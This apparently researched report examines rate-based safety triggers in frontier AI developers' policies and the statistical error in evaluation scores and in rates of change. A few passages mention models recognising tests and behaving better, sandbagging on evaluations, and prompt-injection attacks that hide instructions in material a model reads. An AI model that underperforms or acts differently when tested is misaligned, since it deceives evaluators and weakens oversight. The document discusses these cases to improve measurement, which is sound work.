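# Acting on Trends in Noisy AI Evaluation Metrics

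## What it means to act on a change in an evaluation score

AI developers test their models with evaluations, which produce scores such as the share of programming problems a model solves or how often an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) does something unauthorised. Large developers' safety policies require actions based on these results, such as tightening security or delaying a release, and most of these requirements apply once a model reaches a stated capability. A developer can also act because a score is changing fast, whatever its value. This is harder to do well because every score contains error, and the difference between two scores contains the error of both.

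Suppose a laboratory's capability index, a single number that combines many tests, has risen by about 15 points a year for several years. Its newest model comes out four months after the last one and scores 10 points higher, when the trend predicted 5. Neither score is dangerous under the laboratory's policy. Someone still has to decide whether to tighten safeguards now, which costs money and may delay the launch, or wait for one more model, when tighter safeguards may come too late. The doubled gain could reflect a real change in capability, or it could come from a new testing set-up, a team that tuned the model to the tests, or luck. Anthropic faced a real case like this in April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview.

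### Level triggers and rate triggers

A level trigger is a rule to act when a metric reaches a stated value, and a rate trigger is a rule to act when the metric changes faster than a stated rate.

OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities are mostly level triggers. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, High and Critical, each with its own operational commitments. The "value" is a description of what a model can do, which the company infers from test results and expert judgement. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It ran more evaluations, and *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed the model at the Critical level, which brought stronger safeguards. OpenAI also considered speed that summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes a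 temporary slowdown to a security incident and the possible Critical finding, and adds that rapid progress in internal research had made the safeguards more urgent.

One argument for rate triggers is that they can give earlier warning. Suppose the index in the example becomes dangerous 30 points above today's value, which it would reach in two years on the current trend. If the pace doubles today, a level trigger set at the dangerous value fires in one year. A rate trigger that needs three months of doubled progress fires after a rise of 7.5 points, nine months before the level trigger. But a rate trigger that needs a full year of doubled progress fires on the same day as the level trigger. The early warning therefore depends on using a short window, and measurement error does the most harm when the window is short.

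The other argument is that the rate of change in a score is informative even when nobody knows which level is dangerous. This is the case for automated AI research, where the worry is that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) judge that nobody can yet model how automated research could lead to harm, because there is no precedent. Nobody can say which index score would let a model set off such a speed-up, but a speed-up that has begun should show in the scores. They add that a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) can miss part of what matters in real work and still track how fast capabilities change. That seems right as long as the missing part stays about the same size.

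Anthropic's experience with a level trigger supports the same conclusion. Its policy at the start of 2026 included a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could automate entry-level AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but conceded that ruling out a crossing with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

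We also have reason to care about speed itself, because safeguards take time to build. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. On that view, fast progress is a problem at any level of capability.

Not everyone accepts that rate triggers are early. The online post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's version is too permissive and can't be measured, since the company has defined neither "generational improvement" nor "several months". The post proposes instead a level trigger, which would require a halt when a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as evaluated by an independent body. Anterola and colleagues concede part of this criticism for rate triggers in general, because the jump from one model to the next happened before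 the new model existed, so the measured rate leaves out whatever the new model will add to research. The level trigger also has problems, because somebody has to justify the two-month threshold and build tests long enough to measure it.

### The thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a rate trigger for automated AI research in their safety policies.

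Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold that applies when the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automation rather than more staff or computing power. Doubling here works on a multiplicative scale. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a baseline year, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

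OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Either of two conditions is enough to reach the Critical level in self-improvement. The first is a level trigger, met by an agent that does research better than the best human scientists. The second is a rate trigger, met by a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and does so sustainably for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. The rate trigger measures how long a fixed amount of progress takes, whereas Anthropic measures how much progress occurs in a fixed period.

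Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the loosest wording. Its threshold applies when developers have used a model to speed up AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Progress in aggregate capabilities | Calendar time for one generation of improvement | AI progress, with no stated measure |
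| Size of the change | Two times | Five times | "Substantially" |
| Baseline | The rate expected without significant AI contributions | Progress in 2024 | "Historical rates" |
| Duration | None stated; the company's illustration uses one year | "Several months" | None stated |
| Must AI be the cause? | Yes, but plausibility is enough | Yes | Yes |

The difference in duration offsets much of the difference between five times and two times the speed. Anterola and colleagues count only the progress beyond what the baseline would have brought. Double speed for a year yields one extra year's worth of baseline progress, and so does five times the speed for three months: (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1. They base their own proposal for a common threshold, at five times trend, on this equivalence. It holds only if "several months" means three and both baselines are equal. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's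 condition requires two extra years' worth. OpenAI's threshold is also higher if progress in 2024 was already faster than in the years before it.

The baselines are more questionable than the multiples. Nobody can observe a rate "without significant AI contributions" once AI does contribute significantly, so Anthropic has to estimate it from earlier years. Until version 3.0, the policy named the period 2018 to 2024. Anterola and colleagues argue for a fixed period of this kind, because a baseline that keeps adding recent models will rise along with the acceleration it should detect, and the trigger may never fire. The phrase "historical rates" allows such a moving baseline.

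Anthropic requires the least proof of cause. Its trigger can also be met by an expected doubling that hasn't yet appeared in any score, which partly answers the complaint that rate triggers are backward-looking. Anterola and colleagues would go further and treat faster progress as a reason for more safeguards whatever its cause, because it also brings forward the other risks of AI.

All three texts are changing. Anterola and colleagues compared version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, but version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026. Anthropic's listed changes for 3.3 concern terminology, chemical and biological weapons, and reports on individual models, so the research threshold appears unchanged. The more relevant edit came in April, when version 3.1 clarified that "doubling" refers to aggregate AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Google DeepMind has updated its framework from version 3.0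 to 3.1. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; updated April 2026) presents the main addition as a set of Tracked Capability Levels for spotting less extreme risks sooner. It does not make clear whether the research threshold changed.

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a separate document on legal compliance but still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August the company was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). No replacement seems to have appeared yet, and the new version may not keep the five-times condition.

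Proposals for shared rules address both levels of capability and rates of progress. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, defends limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from the same month, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. He would also let regulators block models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no values for those thresholds.

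### Three metrics of capability

A rate trigger needs a metric that stays on one scale for years. Single benchmarks are poorly suited to this because they saturate. Once models solve nearly every problem, their scores can't reflect further gains.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single capability score per model, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Epoch assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, choosing the values that best fit the results. This can place weak old models and strong new ones on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. The index keeps working as long as the best models score below the maximum on some of its benchmarks, and Epoch can add harder ones. The scores depend on which benchmarks and models are included, although Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the slope over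 time is fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks.

Anthropic computes its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which adds internal benchmarks. It warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, so the difference between a score on one index and a score on the other is meaningless. Outsiders also have less data on the AECI. Anterola and colleagues took their AECI values from the PDF of a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, and warn that the values are somewhat imprecise.

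The time horizon is a metric from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses the stated rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, not to how long the model works. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so people usually give the growth rate as a doubling time, and a straight-line fit should use the logarithm of the horizon. Anterola and colleagues point out that the metric was near its ceiling by May 2026, because METR's set held only a few tasks that the best models could not complete.

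### What an observed score contains

A simple model covers all of these metrics, and safety metrics as well:

observed score = underlying quantity + systematic shift + gaming + noise

The underlying quantity is the capability or safety property that the metric is meant to estimate. Systematic shift is unintended error that moves scores in one direction. Noise is error that has no consistent direction and averages out over independent repetitions. Gaming occurs when a developer, an evaluator or a model moves the metric without a matching change in the underlying quantity, because someone uses the metric to assign rewards or make decisions. The invented examples below involve a programming test and a count of an agent's unauthorised actions.

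| Part | Score on 100 programming tasks | Unauthorised actions per 1,000 agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying quantity | How well the model programs on work of this kind | How often the agent oversteps its permissions in ordinary use |
| Systematic shift | New software for running the model gives it better tools, and scores rise by 3 | A new grader counts harmless file reads as violations, and the count rises |
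| Gaming | The developer trains on near-copies of the tasks before a launch | The model recognises the test and behaves better than it would in use |
| Noise | The same model solves 61 tasks on Monday and 64 on Tuesday | Two batches from the same model show 4 violations and then 7 |

A trigger on change depends on the difference between two observed scores, which is the sum of the changes in the four parts. A systematic shift that stays constant cancels out, so a benchmark with a permanent blind spot can still give a usable rate of change. Changing the grader between two models can make that rate unusable, because the shift may then differ between the two scores. Noise does not cancel, because each score has its own noise.

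Treating the score as a sum is a simplification (near a ceiling, for example, a gain in the underlying quantity barely moves the score). The larger difficulty is that the evaluator sees one number and wants to know four. Anthropic's biology trials, which measure how much a model improves experts' work on laboratory protocols, are an example. The company had fixed a twofold improvement in advance as its warning signal. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues observe that the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the dip may be noise. They also note that a model might underperform if it recognises that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would count as gaming here.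 A third possibility is that Opus 4.6 really was a little worse at the job. These three explanations call for different responses, and the evaluator cannot tell from the scores alone which is right.

### Correcting in proportion to a rate of change

Control engineers have acted on rates of change for about a century. Nicolas Minorsky, who worked on automatic steering for the US Navy, set out the mathematics in 1922 after studying how helmsmen steer. A good helmsman looks at how far the ship is off course and also at how fast it is turning. If the bow is five degrees off but swinging back quickly, he eases the rudder before the ship reaches its course, because otherwise it will overshoot. In the standard controller that grew out of this work, the correction is a sum of three terms:

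correction = P × (present error) + I × (accumulated past error) + D × (rate of change of the error)

P, I and D are constants that the engineer chooses, and "error" means the distance from the target. The last term, the derivative term, makes the controller respond to where the system is heading. A rate trigger is a cruder version of this. The controller's correction grows smoothly with the rate, while the companies' thresholds trigger no response at 1.9 times the baseline and a large one at 2.

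The derivative term is known to be sensitive to sensor noise. Suppose a thermometer errs by up to half a degree and a controller reads it every second. Two readings of a constant temperature can then differ by a full degree, which the controller may compute as a rise of 60 degrees a minute. Reading twice as often doubles this false rate, because the same error is divided by half the time. Engineers therefore filter the signal before computing its rate, which delays the response, or set D to zero, as many industrial controllers do. An AI laboratory that gets a few frontier models a year has too few readings to filter as well as a controller with thousands.

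A developer can limit the speed of AI progress without measuring it. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait after training each new model before its staff may use it for capabilities research on the next one. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the wait as a "control rod" on the automation loop, like the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. The wait doesn't depend on a score, so noise can't trigger it, but it is just as long when progress is slow. Amodei's proposed law would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and cover only models much more capable than their predecessors, so a regulator would have to measure how much capability had changed between two models.

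## How much error an evaluation score carries

The error in an evaluation score comes from several sources, and repeating the test removes only some of it. The rest remains however many times the test is run, because every run uses the same questions, grader and harness (the software that gives the model its tools, time limits and instructions).

| Source of error | Do more runs of the same test reduce it? | What else helps |
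|---|---|---|
| Choice of test items | No | More items, from more independent sources |
| Randomness in the model's answers | Yes | Nothing as simple |
| Graders and harnesses | Only the grader's random variation | Rescoring older models with the new set-up |
| Choice of benchmarks in an index | No | More benchmarks, and the same ones for every model |
| Later revision of the data or analysis | No | Recomputing the whole series |

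### The choice of test items

A model that would solve 80% of all programming problems of some kind may solve 76 or 84 of the particular 100 in a test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the usual statistics for this to language models by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. The standard error is the typical distance between the observed score and the score on that larger set. For a pass rate p on n independent questions it is

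SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points on a test of 100 questions and 1.3 points on a test of 1,000. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score should contain the true rate in 95% of such tests. For 100 questions, that interval runs from 72% to 88%.

Benchmark authors use the problems they can find, write and check rather than a random sample, so the standard error is better read as a minimum estimate of a score's error. It also doesn't measure the error that arises when a whole test contains the wrong kind of question.

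The formula fails when questions come in groups. If ten questions concern one passage of text and the model misreads the passage, it may get all ten wrong. Miller's correction, which he took from the social sciences, is

clustered SE = √(SE² + C / n²)

C is a sum over every pair of different questions in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. Each pair contributes the product of its two questions' deviations from the average score. When a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, C is positive and the error grows. On results from Anthropic's models, Miller found clustered errors 3.05 times the simple ones for DROP, a reading test. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which repeats the same maths questions in many languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

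*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a score varies when problems share templates. It tested a small open model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template yields many variants. When the 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws. When they came from ten templates, with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The simple 95% interval barely changed in width, and it contained the true score in only 51% of these ten-template draws.

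Survey statisticians calculate that drawing m questions from each source multiplies the score's variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between questions from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths templates. Ten variants per template therefore multiply the variance by 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. Sources matter much less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, where ρ was below 0.04 for a typical system. Taking 40 tasks from two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0.

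Correcting for groups using only the test's own data requires a fair number of groups. When Qiu resampled whole sources from the test, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two software projects. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the simple interval accordingly raised this to between 93% and 98%. A laboratory that tracks a trend already has earlier results, so it can make this correction with almost no extra work.

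### Randomness in the model's answers

A model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the questions and a part from the answers:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n

K is the number of times the model answers each question, and only the second part shrinks as K grows. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes the first part 1/12 and the second 1/(6K). On 100 questions, the standard error is then 5.0 points with one answer per question and 3.5 with four, and more answers can't reduce it below 2.9. The analyst must also average the answers to each question before computing the error. Treating four answers to each question as 400 separate questions would give 2.5 points,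 which is too small.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives a score of 93.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, against 94.2% for Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.8 score is averaged over 25 trials, which removes nearly all the randomness in that model's answers, but the difference between the two scores is still only about one question.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to reduce the noise in a score. In his true/false example, a model at temperature zero always gets right the questions it usually got right before, and always gets wrong the ones it usually got wrong. The randomness within each question becomes variance between questions, which rises from 1/12 to 1/4 and which reruns cannot reduce.

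*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds hardware and the test environment to the sources of variation. Repeating the evaluation averages out this variation only if the hardware and environment differ between runs. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work with fixed time limits, Anthropic notes that a slower server completes fewer steps per task. If every run of one model uses the slow server, all its scores are too low, and averaging them doesn't remove the error.

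### Comparing two models

The error of a difference depends on whether the two models answered the same questions. If they took different tests, or if the analyst has only the totals, the standard error is

unpaired SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If they answered the same questions, the analyst can subtract one result from the other question by question and use the variance of those differences, d:

paired SE = √(variance of d / n) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

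Here r is the correlation between the two models' results. It is usually positive, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. So some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" because it requires no extra testing.

Suppose an old model scores 80% and a new one 85% on the same 100 questions. The new model solves 10 that the old one failed and fails 5 that the old one solved, so r is about 0.5. In the 1,000-question version of this example, every count is ten times larger.

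| Questions | Unpaired SE | Unpaired 95% interval for the gain | Paired SE | Paired 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4 points | −5.5 to 15.5 | 3.8 points | −2.5 to 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | 1.7 to 8.3 | 1.2 points | 2.6 to 7.4 |

A test of 100 questions can't rule out that the new model is no better than the old one, with or without pairing. If the test has 1,000 questions, the new model is almost certainly better, but the size of the gain is still uncertain by nearly a factor of three. Dividing the gain by a short time to get a rate of improvement makes the uncertainty worse.

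An evaluator can work out the necessary size in advance. For a 5% risk of reporting a gain that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size δ, Miller's formula comes to about

n = 7.85 × (variance of d) / δ²

With the numbers above, detecting a real gain of 5 points takes about 900 questions without pairing and 460 with it. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations, after an example in which detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969. The example uses a variance of 1/9, but its assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 730. His advice is still reasonable, especially for detecting gains smaller than 3 points.

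### Small tests and rare failures

All the intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Many specialised tests have too few questions for this to hold. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which analysts compute by resampling the observed results, were also too narrow. So were intervals based on Miller's clustered errors when the simulated questions came in groups.

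The shortfall at 100 questions is an average over all pass rates, and it is largest near 0% and 100%. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the standard formula gives an error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%. There is also an "exact" interval, but it tends to be wider than necessary. The choice of interval hardly matters with thousands of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree with Miller on this.

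Safety metrics are often close to 0% or 100%, because a tolerable model rarely fails. Suppose an agent has completed n independent runs with no failures. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a failure, this bound is 0.3%, so an agent that handles a million tasks a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

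Five failures in 1,000 runs give an estimated failure rate of 0.5%. The simple 95% interval is 0.06% to 0.94%, and the 95% Wilson interval is 0.21% to 1.17%, so the highest plausible rate is more than five times the lowest. If the next model fails 10 times in 1,000 runs, the measured rate doubles, even though the true rate may not have changed. When two models have the same true rate and 15 failures between them, the failures split 10 to 5 or more unevenly about 30% of the time. With counts this low, a trigger that fires when the measured rate doubles would often raise a false alarm.

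Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, involve both rare failures and grouped data. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each, when its safeguards were on and its extended reasoning was off. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.23%. But attempts within the same environment are not independent. If each environment counts as a single observation, an attack could still succeed in up to 2.3% of such environments. The attacks were also developed against Opus 4.7, so they may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8, and neither bound accounts for that.

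Another of these tests had only 14 cases, and its headline metric was the share of cases in which at least one of 200 attacks succeeded. With extended reasoning on, that share rose by 7.1 percentage points when Anthropic switched on the safeguards, although the safeguards lowered the success rate of single attacks. The entire increase came from one case, which went from 0 successes in 200 attempts to 1.

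### Graders and test harnesses

In many evaluations, another model grades the answers. Grading each answer several times reduces the grader's random variation but doesn't correct for a grader that is consistently too lenient.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the grader in its tests of harmful requests from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the old grader tended to give extreme scores, while the new one gives more scores in the middle of the scale and catches moderate violations that previously passed as harmless. Anthropic also published new scores for older models to keep this systematic shift out of comparisons. Under the new grader, Opus 4.8 gave harmless responses to 97.98% of the harmful requests and Opus 4.7 to 97.43%. The change of grader can't explain this gain because the same grader produced both scores. An outsider who took the Opus 4.7 score from that model's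 own system card would have mixed the gain with the shift, which the published margins of about ±0.1 points don't account for.

Rescoring works only if the new grader treats all the models alike. It is also harder for conversations than for single answers. Anthropic's multi-turn tests use a second model to play the user, and Anthropic upgraded that model along with the grader. The new simulated user makes more sophisticated and persuasive attempts to obtain harmful help, so the test became harder. Regrading old transcripts wouldn't correct for this, because they contain the old simulated user's messages. A developer has to keep the older models available and run them again.

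Sometimes the original grader is no longer available, as with Gemini-3-Pro, the main judge in DRACO, a benchmark for research reports. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 instead and cites DRACO's finding that the choice of judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. A shift of that size hardly matters for identifying the best system, but when someone measures a rate of change across the switch, the shift could be larger than several generations of real progress.

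Changes in the harness have similar effects. On BrowseComp, a web-search test, Anthropic blocked more pages that might leak the answers and changed how the model manages long contexts, then reran the older models. Opus 4.7's score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, changed after Anthropic fixed a bug in a zoom tool and raised the limit on the length of each response. Such fixes make the scores more accurate, but they also create a jump in any series that includes scores from before and after them.

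### The choice of benchmarks in an index

An index such as the AECI averages out some of the quirks of individual benchmarks, but the score still depends on which benchmarks are included. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an AECI of 162.1 for that model, with a 95% interval of 158.0 to 167.3, based on 40 benchmarks. Claude Mythos 5 scores 161.3, with an interval of 157.3 to 165.4, based on 67 benchmarks. Anthropic calls the two statistically indistinguishable. At 15 points a year, the pace in the opening example, the interval for Opus 5 spans about seven months of progress.

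Anthropic produces these intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the middle 95% of the results. Each end of the interval therefore depends on the two or three most extreme refits. A larger problem is that any two subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the refits resemble one another more than indexes built from fresh benchmarks would.

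For a simple average, the size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the index were the plain average of m benchmark scores whose standard deviation is s. Its sampling error would be s/√m. The average of k benchmarks, drawn without repeats from the same m, varies around the full average with a standard deviation of

(s/√k) × √(1 − k/m)

With k = 0.8m, this comes to half of s/√m. The spread between refits would be only half the sampling error, so an interval that reflected the full sampling error would be twice as wide. Anthropic doesn't mention any rescaling when it describes the error bars. If there was none and the AECI behaves like an average, the interval for Opus 5 should run from about 154 to 172. The AECI is not an average, so the true factor may not be two, but the published intervals are probably still too narrow to show how much the scores would have changed with a different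 choice of benchmarks.

Comparisons between models should be less affected by this error. Each refit gives every model a score, so Anthropic could compute the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in each refit and publish an interval for that difference. To the extent that both models were tested on the same benchmarks, much of the error would cancel, as it does with paired questions.

The set of benchmarks also changes between publications. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 benchmarks instead of the 25 behind earlier launches, and rightly recomputed the older models' scores on the same 11. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 158.3. These scores can be compared with each other, but not with those in other system cards.

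### Later revision of the data

A published score can change long after the test. Anthropic refits the whole AECI whenever it adds models, which slightly shifts older models' scores. Anthropic describes these shifts as well within the error bars. That is less reassuring for a rate trigger than for a level trigger, because the error bars are several points wide and a few months of progress is only a few points.

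METR's time horizons have wider intervals than the AECI, and METR has revised them too. Its 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of about 6.5. If horizons double every four months, the interval spans 11 months of progress. Running the model again on the same tasks would narrow the interval only slightly. Narrowing it further requires more long tasks, which are expensive because skilled people have to spend days completing them.

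In March 2026 METR corrected its analysis, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% even though the models and their test results had not changed. A 20% cut is small compared with the interval for Mythos Preview, but because it affected the recent end of the series, it reduced the measured growth as well as the latest values. A developer or regulator who subtracts an old published value from a new one includes every such revision in the result, so both values should come from the same version of the series.

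## Why a rate of change is noisier than a score

A rate of progress is the difference between two scores divided by the time between them. It includes the errors in both scores, and dividing by a short time magnifies them. This is a problem for a rate trigger, because evaluators have to apply it to the newest models soon after they appear.

### The variance of a slope

Take two models with scores C₁ and C₂ and release dates Δt years apart. The measured rate is

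r = (C₂ − C₁) / Δt

Suppose each score has an error with standard deviation σ and the two errors are independent. The variances add, so the difference has a variance of 2σ². Dividing by Δt then divides the variance by Δt²:

variance of r = 2σ² / Δt²

The standard error of the rate is therefore about 1.41σ / Δt, so halving the time between the two scores doubles it. The error in the difference stays the same, but a shorter time leaves less real progress to measure. The intervals that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 imply a standard error of about 2.2 points per score, or 3.1 points for the difference. If scores rise by 15 points a year, real progress over a month is only 1.25 points, which is less than half that error.

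An analyst with more than two models can fit a straight line through all of them. For n models at equal intervals over a span of T years, the slope has

variance = 12σ² × (n − 1) / (T² × n × (n + 1))

This is again 2σ²/T² with two models, and also with three, because the middle model falls on the average date and doesn't affect the slope. The table applies both formulas to a company that releases a model every two months, with σ at 2.2 points.

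| Models | Span | Standard error, first and last model only | Standard error, fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | 18.7 points a year | 18.7 points a year |
| 3 | 4 months | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 6 months | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 8 months | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 12 months | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the longer span. The extra models within a span help only a little.

When models arrive at a steady pace, n grows with T, and the variance of the fitted slope falls roughly as 1/T³. The time needed to reach a given precision then grows with σ to the power of two thirds, so eight times the noise should mean waiting four times as long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, reports a similar figure from simulated benchmark results in which capabilities suddenly accelerated. Detecting the acceleration took 4.1 times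 as long on average when the noise was raised from half to four times its normal level. The close match may be partly luck, because the detection method also had to estimate when the acceleration began.

### Errors that two scores share

Independence is a pessimistic assumption when both models took many of the same tests. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes

variance of r = 2σ² × (1 − ρ) / Δt²

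As with paired questions, errors that the two scores share cancel in the difference. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors lowers the error of the difference from 3.1 points to 2.2. Models released close together probably share more benchmarks than models released years apart, because developers retire tests that have become too easy. That would offset some of the noise that a short gap adds to the rate.

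Scoring two models on the same benchmarks doesn't remove errors that are specific to one model. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable set could emphasise or play down that model's strengths. The model's predecessor may have had different strengths, so this error won't necessarily cancel when the two scores are compared.

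The newest score also tends to have the largest error. Most of the benchmarks in the AECI were too easy for Mythos Preview, so only a few helped determine its position on the scale. If the new score has an error of 4.4 points and the old one 2.2, the difference has an error of 4.9 points.

### A proposed threshold at five times the baseline

Anterola and colleagues want all companies to share a threshold that a model crosses by making AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Their test has three steps. The evaluator chooses an index, estimates a baseline rate r₀ from a fixed period, and then computes the rate for the newest model n from its score C and release date t:

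rₙ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁) / (tₙ − tₙ₋₁)

The threshold is crossed if

rₙ / r₀ ≥ 5 and tₙ − tₙ₋₁ ≥ 3 months

Only frontier models count, meaning those that score higher than every earlier model from the same company. A company that releases frontier models more often than every three months could never meet the second condition, so the evaluator goes back to the most recent frontier model that is at least three months older.

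Anterola and colleagues applied the test to Mythos Preview, which had an AECI of 161. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days earlier, so they compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5. They also calculated the ratio for the 61-day gap as an illustration.

| Comparison | Scores | Gap | Rate | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 122 to 138 | 357 days | 16.36 points a year | 1 |
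| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 days | 43.58 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 152 to 161 | 61 days | 53.85 | 3.29 |

Neither ratio reaches five, so they conclude that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. The model would have needed a score of 175 to reach the threshold over 134 days.

The baseline gain and the 134-day gain are both 16 points, so the ratio of 2.66 is 357 days divided by 134. Misreading each of the two newer scores by up to half a point could put the ratio anywhere between 2.5 and 2.8.

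The dates matter at least as much. Anterola and colleagues would prefer the date a model became available inside the company, but companies don't always publish it. Using release dates also lets a company lower its measured rate by delaying a launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the system card. If Opus 4.5 was also used internally for six weeks before its release, the gap between the two models would stay at 134 days. If it was used internally for only one week, the gap would shrink to 99 days and the ratio would rise to 3.6.

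### How often noise looks like a doubling

The false-alarm rates below are an original calculation and do not come from Anterola and colleagues or Anthropic. They are for a hypothetical company whose true pace is exactly 16.36 points a year and whose scores have independent, bell-shaped errors of 2.2 points. For now, the baseline is assumed to be known perfectly.

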